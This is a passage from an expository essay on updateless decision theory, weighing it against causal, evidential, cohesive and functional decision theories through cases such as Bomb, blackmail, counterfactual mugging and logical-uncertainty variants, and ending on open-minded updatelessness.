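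The same trouble can arise with finitely many choices, as in Reed Richter's variation on Death in Damascus, although this case brings back a predictor. The man is now in the desert, tired and thirsty, an hour's walk from each city. Night will fall in five hours, and if he is still outside, jackals will eat him. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He dithers for about four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have foreseen this, and would gladly have bound himself to walk straight to either one.

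A defender of CDT can insist on judging each act separately. Every piece that Eve accepts makes her better off, given what she does about the rest. Greene says that anyone who cares only about what each act causes should grant that such agents meet with disaster. Also, the fact that Eve would have bound herself to stop doesn't by itself show that she should stop when she isn't bound. Meacham claims only that these cases count against CDT and EDT, which might still be the best theories overall.

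### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts open to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is:

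CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w, ic gives the agent's initial credences, and iu gives her initial utilities. The colon can be read as ordinary conditional probability, which gives an evidential version of the theory, or causally, which gives a causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present decision problem.

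In Satan's Apple no strategy has the highest value, because taking one more piece is always better than stopping at any finite number. Meacham therefore lets agents choose any strategy whose value is within a tiny margin of the upper limit, and UDT needs a similar amendment. But his theory permits Eve to stop without requiring her to. For each piece, some good enough strategy has her accept it, so if she picked a new strategy every time, she could take the whole apple without breaking the rule.

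Meacham also gives a second version, which depends only on the agent's present state of mind:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here u gives her current utilities, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that her initial credences were icᵢ. The versions differ if her values change. Someone who used to care about everyone's happiness and now cares only about money would rank strategies by happiness in the first version and by money in the second.

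Neither version requires her to have made a plan or a resolution. She can also act on what she has learned, because the strategy takes her current credences as part of its input. Some people complained to Meacham that she should do what is reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by her current credences, the complaint assumes that the standard view is correct. He thinks the case for any decision theory depends on whether its prescriptions are intuitively right.

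The evidential version is very close to UDT. One difference is that a UDT policy assigns acts to observations, while a comprehensive strategy assigns them to combinations of credences, utilities and available acts. Only a UDT policy could therefore prescribe different acts after two observations that left an agent with the same credences, utilities and available acts. Another difference is that Dai thinks of the agent as a program that may run in many places, whereas Meacham's theory coordinates one person's choices at different times. In a footnote, Meacham suggests extending his theory by giving every possible agent a strategy and ranking these assignments by an objective prior.

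The causal version is further from UDT. Greene thinks Meacham needs it, because followers of the evidential version would give up smoking in the lesion problem. But he doubts that followers of the causal version would reliably take one box in Newcomb's problem. A strategy can cause the predictor to expect one box only if the agent starts to follow it before he makes his forecast. Her initial credences, as Greene understands them, are those she would have without any evidence, even about what time it is. Let r be her initial credence that she is located before the forecast. If the predictor is nearly perfect, a one-boxing strategy has an expected gain of r × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so it is better only if r is above 0.001.

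Nobody seems able to say what r is. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it relies on logical counterfactuals rather than on causes and times. But *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that FDT is ill-defined because the logical counterfactuals it requires don't exist. This argument does not apply to UDT.

Cohesive decision theory has a drawback that Meacham admits. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, and the calculation assumes that she will follow it. UDT has the same problem if the policies it compares include ones the agent won't carry out.

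### Whether a theory endorses itself

We can also use these cases to test whether a decision theory recommends itself. Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls a theory self-recommending if its followers' behavior is among the strategies it ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or give in to temptation, since they have other reasons to distrust their future choices. Even for other agents, EDT doesn't recommend itself when the boxes are transparent, and CDT doesn't recommend itself in Satan's Apple.

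*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* reports that defenders of UDT usually conclude there seems little point in building an agent that updates if it wants to stop updating as soon as it can. The post rejects this conclusion as premature because designers care about how well an agent performs in the real world.

The argument would also be stronger if UDT were known to endorse itself. It does so in the transparent-box problem, because the payoffs there depend only on the agent's policy and she already follows the policy that is best by her prior. Whether it does so in general is an open question. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results on "tiling", the researchers' term for agents keeping their properties over time, for various versions of UDT. A commenter on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* thinks the conjecture that UDT endorses itself is probably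 false, because choosing what to become is a different decision from the ones that come later.

### Putting a decision procedure into a problem

Abram Demski gives a separate argument for UDT, which starts from the definition of a decision problem. On the usual view, a decision problem consists of what an agent believes, wants and can do at a particular moment. Demski calls this a decision-point instead. He defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions, and a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to histories of the world, perhaps with some chance involved.

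A decision problem takes a procedure as input and determines what happens. The outcome can depend on what the procedure chooses at several decision-points, some of which may be hypothetical, as when the predictor works out what the agent would do if she saw the million. The problem has access only to the procedure's choices, so Demski, like Greene, excludes payoffs that depend on how an agent reaches her decision.

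Some procedures don't fit some problems. In the smoking lesion problem, someone who knows she follows CDT knows she will smoke whether or not she has the lesion. Her smoking is therefore no evidence that she has it, and she can't believe that the statistics about smokers apply to her. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of her situation and then blame her theory for the result. He wants problems to be calibrated, which means that the agent's beliefs match what happens when her procedure is in the problem, and he offers two definitions of calibration.

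A problem is *observation-calibrated* if it supplies an observation each time it consults the procedure, and the agent's probabilities equal the true probabilities given that observation. The condition does not apply to observations that have no chance of occurring. Suppose a follower of CDT faces the transparent boxes, and a perfect predictor decides whether to fill the large box by predicting what she would do if she saw $1 million in it. She would take both boxes, so he leaves the large one empty. In the hypothetical case he considers, she is certain that the million is there, but this does not violate the condition because she never actually sees it. The problem is fair to her, and she gets $1,000, while an updateless agent gets $1 million.

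*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate on average over all the occasions when she has them, including those when the predictor merely imagines her. The same follower of CDT now violates the condition, because the predictor has imagined her being certain of a million that isn't there. We could fix this by having her believe only that she *seems* to see a million and allow for the possibility that the predictor is imagining her. If she cares what the real agent receives, she may now have reason to leave the $1,000, because an imagined choice to leave it causes the predictor to fill the real box. An updateful agent who allows for this possibility can therefore reach the same decision as an updateless one.

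Demski's argument for UDT uses observation calibration:

1. We should judge a decision procedure by its average utility in the problems that we can fairly put it into.
2. A problem is fair to a procedure if it is observation-calibrated.
3. In any such problem, no procedure has a higher average utility than one that follows the best policy by the problem's own probabilities.
4. So the best policy is the standard by which we should judge decisions.

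The third premise is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over the other two. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. We can redescribe nearly any problem that meets the stricter condition so that it is observation-calibrated, but the reverse seems to require limits on what powerful predictors can do. He could imagine changing his mind about this. The stricter condition also requires a view on what probability an agent should assign to being imaginary, which is controversial. Under that condition, the beliefs she ought to have might change just because the predictor imagined her in some situation, even if it did nothing as a result.

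David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, would have objected to requiring calibration, because he thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational, including those who don't know their own methods of decision. Demski answers that nobody designing an agent would build in such a flaw on purpose, and that agents can learn how they tend to behave. But he accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and regards calibration as a stand-in for a proper account of how they learn.

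He also concedes that UDT, unlike CDT and EDT, needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply. If an agent's prior differs from the problem's probabilities, the policy she picks may do badly, so no single updateless procedure is best in every calibrated problem.

The first premise will not persuade someone who judges acts one at a time. She wants to know what to do now that she can see the million, and how well agents who use her procedure do on average seems irrelevant to her. However, Demski also argues that a single agent's decisions shouldn't work against each other.

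## The objection that it chooses known losses

An updateless agent sometimes takes an option she knows will leave her worse off than another she could have taken. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory. MacAskill raises the objection against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, but a follower of UDT makes the same choice in the case he relies on.

MacAskill starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain which state of nature she is in and how much utility each of her actions would yield should choose the action that yields the most. He regards this as a constraint on any plausible decision theory, because someone who knows exactly what each option leads to doesn't need to calculate expected utilities.

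### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and left it empty if he expected her to take Left. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, he explains that he expected her to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

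This leaves open what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, the real agent can have the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor would then expect her to take Left, so he would leave it empty. If he mistakenly put a bomb there, she would take Right and pay the $100, and UDT would agree with MacAskill that she should. The objection therefore needs a predictor who forecasts what she would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026) restates the case in this way, and its predictor need not simulate her. From here on, "Bomb" means this version, with Right still costing $100.

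Let L be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. She will take Left if it is empty, so we only need to compare her possible responses to the bomb.

| Her policy on seeing the bomb | He forecasts correctly | He errs (probability 10⁻²⁴) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and she loses nothing | She burns to death | 10⁻²⁴ × L |
| Take Right | She pays $100 | Left is empty, and she loses nothing | Just under $100 |

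Taking Left is the better policy if 10⁻²⁴ × L is less than $100, that is, if L is less than about $10²⁶. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing a billion dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁵ dollars.

Yet an agent who sees the bomb and follows this policy knowingly dies in agony to save $100, and nobody else is left to benefit. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live.

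### Stakes, certainty and other worlds

Part of the horror comes from the stakes. One commenter on MacAskill's note imagines a button that pays $100 and carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and thinks most people wouldn't press it. Pressing the button is the same gamble as having the policy of taking Left. Someone who would refuse to press it even on reflection must think burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, so UDT recommends that she take Right. It recommends Left only to people who would press the button.

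High stakes make the objection more vivid, but it doesn't depend on them. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err more often. If he errs 1% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and the policy of taking Right costs $99. An updateless agent who sees that Left carries the fine therefore takes Left anyway, and pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. Her choice is no longer horrifying, but it still looks pointless, as does handing over $100 in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails.

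The objection also doesn't depend on complete certainty. If the boxes are closed and there is no note, followers of EDT and UDT both take Left, since it is almost certainly empty if they do, and this seems reasonable enough. Now suppose the agent looks through frosted glass and becomes 99% confident that she can see a bomb. By her present beliefs, taking Left has an expected loss of 0.99 × L, and it seems almost as mad as it would if she were certain.

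She still acts for the sake of a world she knows is not the actual one. This separates Bomb from some other cases in which an updateless agent accepts a known loss. Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if he pays the driver after reaching town, because he knows by then that paying will only make him poorer. But he is alive in the actual world because he is someone who pays.

| Situation | Cost of following the policy now | Chance that someone with this policy ends up here | Has the policy helped her in the actual world? |
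|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | The driver's fee | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | $1,000 | 99% | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $100 | 50% | No |
| Bomb with a $1,000 fine | $900 | 1% | No |
| Bomb | Her life, less the $100 she saves | 1 in 10²⁴ | No |

In each of the five situations, Guaranteed Payoffs rules out following the policy. Someone who would pay the driver but wouldn't take Left therefore can't accept the principle as it stands. She needs a narrower principle, perhaps that an agent should never accept a known loss merely for the sake of a world she knows isn't actual.

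An example from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes even this compromise harder to accept. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay of 29 June 2026, he imagines that everyone has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a sleeper only if he expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Judged in advance, a policy of cutting is better as long as the harm of losing the leg is less than about 99.9% of the value of waking. The policy has certainly helped the agent, since she is awake because of it, but cutting off her leg still seems crazy.

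The structure is the same as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where paying may seem right partly because of gratitude and promise-keeping. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests removing these influences by making the driver a mean, unconscious AI system. It demands that the man burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before he reaches the cash machine. Anyone who would burn the money but keep her leg is probably responding to the size of the loss.

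### Blackmail and what is still open to choice

Bomb is so strange that one might hesitate to rely heavily on it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches a similar verdict using a more familiar situation, blackmail. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay. The man knows that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone.

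Under functional decision theory (FDT), a blackmail victim should refuse to pay because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay, because he is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat.

One reader objected that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Suppose ruin would cost the man $100,000, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse and threatens 1 − e of those who would pay. A policy of refusing costs e × $100,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if e is below about one in 100,000. If e is 1%, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs 99 cents, so an updateless agent pays.

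Schwarz agrees that the advice depends on the error rate, but points out that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible, which is enough for his objection. The calculation does show that an updateless agent won't always refuse, since she refuses a small demand only if agents who refuse hardly ever receive one.

In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, and if FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends that he have children.

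UDT gives the same advice if his prior links the two choices strongly enough. Suppose he values a childless life at 10, a life with children at 4 and never existing at 0. If the probability that his father had children is 0.9 when the son's policy is to have them and 0.2 when it is not, then the policy of having children has an expected value of 3.6, and the policy of remaining childless has an expected value of 2. UDT therefore tells him to have children, even though he already exists and would get 10 rather than 4 by remaining childless.

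Some readers replied that the father can't have faced the same choice. If each generation procreated only to secure its own existence, the first would have had no reason to start. Schwarz answered that the man need only have reason to *believe* that his father faced it. This keeps the example consistent, although the man might stop believing this if he thought about his earlier ancestors.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT's followers are more successful. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. He thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. An updateless agent who accepts a known loss always does worse than an updateful one by that test, though she does better by the test her defenders prefer, which takes into account how likely she is to face the problem. Schwarz accepts that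 he can't prove his test is the right one, and that neither side can establish its verdict about blackmail from neutral premises.

He adds that there are other ways to get the benefits of refusing. Someone with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than give in, so he would refuse even under CDT. Pride changes what he wants without changing his decision theory, but a change in desires would help in Bomb only if the agent came to want to burn.

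### The defenders' replies

Defenders most often answer that the bad outcome almost never happens to an agent with the recommended policy. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's note, compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. Another commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares MacAskill's argument to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed.

These comparisons support having the policy, but they don't settle whether to carry it out. The passengers boarded before they knew their plane would crash. Someone who learned at the gate that it would crash would stay behind, even though flying is a good policy. The agent in Bomb also knows about the loss in time to avoid it.

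A closer analogy is a gambler who has lost and must decide whether to pay. The second commenter imagines a predictor who offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she stands to win $2 or lose $1. If she wins, he pays only if he predicted that she would pay after losing. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, while a policy of backing out is worth nothing. Paying after a loss violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but it seems much more sensible than taking Left. The agent also loses the bet half the time, as in counterfactual mugging, so the rarity of the loss can't be the whole defence.

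A stronger appeal to rarity starts with an agent who isn't quite sure of her own policy and thinks the odds are a million to one that she would take Left. When she sees the bomb, she should revise this to odds of 10¹⁸ to one that she will take *Right*, because the predictor almost never puts a bomb in front of people who would take Left. So almost anyone who meets the problem can expect to survive it. But the occasional agent who does follow UDT still has to choose, and this argument gives her no further reason to take Left and burn.

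Other defenders say that nobody could be as certain as Bomb requires. MacAskill replies that whatever an agent counts as evidence has probability 1 for her, and that we could in any case state a similar principle for someone who is only nearly certain.

UDT's recommendation can change if the agent doubts the story. If she knows that she would take Left and sees a bomb there, she has far more reason to suspect that the predictor was a fraud than that she has met his one error in 10²⁴. Let m be the prior probability that Left would contain a bomb whatever she chose. The policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about m × L, and the policy of taking Right loses about $100, so taking Left is better only if L is below $100/m. If m is one in a million, UDT has her take Right as long as burning to death is worse for her than losing $100 million.

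A realistic follower of UDT might therefore save herself, but this depends on the numbers. A philosopher may also stipulate that the follower has no such doubts, and in the version with a $1,000 fine, the objection still applies even if her doubts are much larger. If m is one in a thousand and the predictor is otherwise nearly perfect, taking Left costs about $1 on average and taking Right costs about $100.

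A further reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs begs the question. It requires the agent to compare her options by what she knows now, which an updateless agent declines to do. EDT satisfies the principle as well as CDT, so commenters who complain that MacAskill is judging FDT by the standards of CDT are not quite right, but both theories are updateful. Demski notes that if we deleted the predictor from Bomb and left only the two boxes and their contents, followers of CDT and EDT would regard it as the same problem. For him, the error rate is part of the problem and determines which probabilities to use.

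MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, entails that UDT is wrong in these cases, but it can still be a good reason to reject UDT there if it is independently plausible. Most people would accept it before hearing of any predictor. It loses some of this support when they consider Parfit's hitchhiker, and regains some when they consider Bomb. The claim that an agent should rank policies by her prior also needs independent support, because someone who finds Guaranteed Payoffs plausible won't accept that claim without argument.

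Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but doesn't think it decisive. He would be happy to pay the driver. If he had a device that would blow off his arm unless he paid, he would gladly strap it on in the desert, so he wonders why he shouldn't learn to keep commitments without one. He also suspects that much of the dispute is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is good to be the kind of person who pays, and they may disagree only about whether to call paying "rational".

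That seems inadequate for Bomb. An agent who has made no commitment and is looking at the bomb still has to take one of the boxes, and she will not decide which by choosing a word. Carlsmith himself thinks that such cases can produce real inner conflict. *Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory* defends taking Left as loyalty to one's past self but allows that the act may be irrational. On that view, Guaranteed Payoffs could still be true of acts.

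Carlsmith's best argument is aimed at people who already take one box in the original Newcomb's problem. Suppose the boxes are in an attic, and an agent takes the opaque box downstairs, opens it and finds the million. The other box is still in the attic with $1,000 in it, and nothing stops her from going back. If she should go back for the $1,000, it is hard to see why she should have left it there. One-boxers who accept Guaranteed Payoffs need an answer to this, but the argument has no force for two-boxers. Carlsmith also admits that an agent who gives up the principle, and is therefore willing to destroy value for certain, loses a useful check on bad reasoning.

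### Objections to FDT that may not apply to UDT

Some of the other objections that MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog raise against FDT concern logical counterfactuals, and these do not automatically apply to UDT if we state it with ordinary conditional probabilities.

FDT depends on there being a fact about which physical processes compute the agent's decision function, and MacAskill doubts there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and none wherever ours would show one. It could be computing the negative of each answer, or doing the same sums as ours in a notation where the minus sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machinery settles which algorithm it runs. Worse, if we are free to interpret processes as we like, part of the US economy might compute the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine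 the economy changing with her choice.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay thinks that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation may solve the problem, and that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Demski suggests that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as many people take probabilities to be. But he agrees that less indeterminacy is better, and that a successful account would have to exclude the economy.

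To apply UDT's formula, the agent needs to know how probable each history is given her policy. The formula doesn't include algorithms, and if she thinks the predictor's forecast will match her choice, the notation he uses doesn't matter. She must still be able to tell what counts as her observation or her action, but so must followers of CDT and EDT.

MacAskill makes a similar objection about sharp jumps. Suppose a lesion makes people take one box and also causes the million to be in the opaque box. FDT treats the link between the choice and the money as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the lesion's workings gradually become more like those of someone who predicts the agent's choice. At some point FDT must switch to recommending one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

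Commenters replied that any theory has sharp jumps in what it recommends. A traveller will switch hotels when the price of one rises far enough above the price of the other. But she switches at the point where the two are equally good, so a small mistake would make almost no difference. MacAskill worries that the *values* of the options might jump. If FDT treated the lesion as either computing the agent's decision function or not, one-boxing could go from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to hundreds of thousands of dollars better in a single step. A defender of FDT could avoid this by allowing for degrees of dependence, or for uncertainty about it.

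UDT with conditional probabilities avoids this problem. If the forecast matches the agent's policy with probability r, the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This difference changes smoothly with r, so UDT's recommendation switches only where the two options are equally good, whether a lesion or a mind produces the match.

For the same reason, UDT satisfies a principle that Bentham's Bulldog uses against FDT. He describes two predictors who always make the same forecasts, one by checking for a gene and the other by running a simulation. He thinks that FDT recommends two-boxing with the first and one-boxing with the second, even though it can't matter which of them filled the box. A reader replied that FDT recommends two-boxing with both, because a simulation that always agrees with the gene doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. A follower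 of UDT doesn't need this argument, because the probabilities given her policy are the same with both predictors.

But relying on conditional probabilities can also lead to known losses. MacAskill imagines a predictor who goes by nationality, putting the million in the opaque box for Scots, who tend to take one box, and leaving it empty for the English, who tend to take both. An Englishwoman who knows this gains nothing by taking one box. Under FDT, CDT and EDT she takes both, and several commenters agree that she should.

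A follower of UDT compares policies by her prior, without updating on her nationality. Suppose that, under this prior, someone whose policy is to take one box whatever her nationality has an 80% chance of being Scottish, and someone with any other policy has at most a 50% chance. Always taking one box then has an expected value of $800,000, and no other policy has an expected value above $501,000. So the Englishwoman leaves the $1,000 and takes a box that she knows is empty. She loses the $1,000 only because her policy is evidence of her nationality under that prior, not because anyone has examined her policy or responded to it.

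## Which beliefs the policy is judged by

The Englishwoman takes an empty box because, under her prior, her policy is evidence of her nationality. If she had thought it was no evidence, she would have taken both boxes. So we can't identify "the policy that looked best in advance" without saying which prior to use.

Abram Demski concedes that UDT needs this extra ingredient and that CDT and EDT don't. The agent can't get it from its present beliefs. Suppose two people meet Omega after his coin has landed tails. Both are now certain of tails, but one used to give heads a probability of 50% and the other only 0.5%. By the second person's prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50. If both follow UDT, the person who thought the coin was fair pays and the other refuses.

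In a puzzle, we take the prior from the story. Omega says that he tossed a fair coin and that it landed tails. To give heads and tails ½ each, we had to decide that the prior should include the coin's fairness but not the result of the toss.

Accuracy can't be the reason for this choice. The most accurate prior would have given tails a probability of 1, and an updateless agent with that prior keeps her $100. A defender of UDT therefore needs some other standard for priors.

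### What observation cannot correct

An updateless agent can still learn a lot from evidence. Suppose her prior allows for a trick coin with two tails, and Omega shows her that he used one. She can refuse to pay him without reducing what he would pay her on heads, as long as that payment depends only on what she would do after seeing a fair coin. In ordinary problems, where updateless and updateful agents choose the same actions, evidence makes up for a poor prior equally well for both.

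It can't do so when her choice in this world affects what she receives in another. Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants admire updateful agents. They reward anyone living there whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Let λ be the prior probability that she lives in Lizard World, and R the reward. A policy of paying on Earth is worth (1 − λ) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth λ × R. She therefore refuses if R is more than $4,950 when λ is ½, or more than about $4.95 billion when λ is one in a million.

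Even after fifty years on Earth without seeing a talking lizard, an updateless agent still gives Lizard World its prior probability, λ. An updateful agent on Earth would give Lizard World a probability of 0 and ignore it.

One reader objected that updateful agents have the same problem. Someone might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks the problem is worse for UDT. Evidence can count for or against such a god, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses may give him little weight. Evidence about where the agent is doesn't change λ, and Lizard World isn't especially complicated.

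Another reader pointed out that other worlds might reward the opposite policy and so cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, though he doubts that everything cancels. An agent with a broad prior would probably still face many situations in which imaginary worlds affected her choice more than anything she knew about her own.

### Paying every week for the same toss

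Demski has another case in which the prior is perfectly reasonable. A coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and she pays. A week later he asks again, explaining that he is still going by the same toss. He will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000 in each week for which he predicted that she would pay on tails.

| Weekly payments | Loss on tails | Gain on heads | Value of the policy in advance |
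|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |
| n | $100n | $10,000n | $4,950n |

After n payments, she has lost $100n and gained nothing. By her prior, the next payment is still worth $4,950, exactly as much as the first. A policy of stopping at any point is worth less than a policy of continuing, so a follower of UDT never stops. (This assumes that she can afford the payments and that $100 always matters equally to her. If Omega really comes for ever, she must also discount the future, or the sums would be infinite.)

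If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the policy would have the same value in advance, but she would almost certainly profit. Over 100 weeks, a single head would bring in $10,000 and the other 99 weeks would cost $9,900, so she would lose money only if every toss landed tails, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. With only one toss, she has an even chance of paying all her life and receiving nothing.

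Demski expects the example to persuade mainly people who already share his doubts. As one reader noted, Omega might as well come once and ask for a standing order, and someone who would pay $10,000 for an even chance of $1 million should agree to that too. The repetition adds no new argument against paying, but it does rule out the tempting compromise of paying for a while and then stopping. Someone who stops after two years can't cite anything she has learned, because she knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails. She needs a reason to change her prior that isn't evidence about the coin.

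### Facts the agent could have worked out

Omega can also run the mugging without a coin. He tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks her for $100 because it is even. If the digit had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid if it were even.

To someone who hasn't worked out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so a policy of paying appears to be worth $4,950. Ignorance of facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow for it, because they give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If the agent's prior obeys them, it gives an odd digit a probability of 0, and she refuses to pay. She pays only if her prior is that of someone who hasn't done the calculation. We therefore have to decide how much mathematics the prior includes.

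*Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a post on LessWrong, offers a reason for her to give weight to a world that she can prove impossible. In its example, an AI has to write a program that will face this mugging, and the AI will receive the program's winnings and bear its losses. The program can compute the digit, but the AI can't and only has to decide whether the program should pay. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that bets on unknown digits will make it pay. If the AI would refuse to pay after computing the digit, it has reason to replace itself beforehand with something that would pay. To avoid this conflict, it seems to need a "logical prior" that never changes. It would then have to pay even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

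The argument covers only facts the agent was once unsure of. A commenter on the post observes that if Omega had used the fact that 1 = 1, nobody would have agreed to the bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) similarly holds that an agent too "stupid" to compute the digit should pay, and contrasts her with a "smart" one. Whether an agent should pay would then depend on how good she was at arithmetic when she started.

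People call the coin fair because they can't predict it, and before the calculation they can't predict the digit either. The digit could never have been odd, but in a deterministic universe the coin could never have landed heads, given exactly how Omega tossed it.

This answer seems right about probability. But while we can describe a world in which the coin lands heads and work out what Omega does there, it is much less clear what he does in a world where the 10,000th digit is odd.

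Suppose he uses the next digit instead, which is 5. He must now predict what the agent would do if the digit were even and she had checked. He could simulate telling her that it is even, but the simulated agent would check and find that it is odd. She could exploit this by paying only when her calculation contradicts him. She would get $10,000 whenever the digit was odd and never lose $100, so by the prior of someone who doesn't know the digit, her policy would be worth $5,000. That is $50 more than always paying, so she would do best by updating on her own arithmetic.

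Omega can block this by tampering with the simulation so that her calculation comes out even. Another suggestion is that Omega compare proofs, and treat her as someone who pays if "if the digit is even, she pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, she refuses". But if the digit is odd, any proof of that also proves that she refuses if it is even, because anything follows from a false assumption. One commenter therefore asks why an agent should be penalised when the proof that the digit is odd is so short that the proof that she pays can't be much shorter.

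In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov argues that the puzzle violates UDT's assumption that the set of possible worlds is fixed and that the agent learns from observations only which of them she is in. But she can learn from a calculation that one of those worlds was never possible, which changes the value of every policy. He tentatively concludes that she should not pay.

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. A digit of pi has put the paperclip maximizer in control of the universe, where it can make 10¹⁰ paperclips or let the other agent make 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been different, their positions would have been reversed. Before either knew the digit, a deal that whoever gained control would hand it over gave the paperclip maximizer an expected ½ × 10²⁰ paperclips, compared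 with ½ × 10¹⁰ without the deal. Once it knows the digit, it gets no paperclips from the deal. Dai asks whether the two should bargain as if they knew less than they do, and leaves the question open.

The argument from the AI and its program gives a designer who doesn't know the digit a good reason to build something that pays, but it is a weaker reason to pay for someone who already knows the digit and is deciding what to do. As another commenter says, "what kind of AI should I write?" is an easier question than which decision theory to follow.

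### Revising the prior when new hypotheses come to mind

An agent's prior may also leave out something she never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. He will swerve if her policy is never to swerve, so she adopts that policy.

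Then she sees him drive straight on. It occurs to her for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning that he never swerves, whatever her policy. Let p be the prior probability that he is crazy. Never swerving is worth −10p, and swerving when he drives on is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 10%.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of it, and follows the policy that is best by that prior among those still available. If she settles on a prior probability of ½ that the other driver is crazy, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves. This procedure differs from conditionalisation, because if she settles on 5%, she drives on and crashes even though she can now be sure that the other driver is crazy.

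The result depends on whether she ends up above or below 10%. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for such cases, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses but doesn't fix the probability of the new one. Macé and colleagues leave this open.

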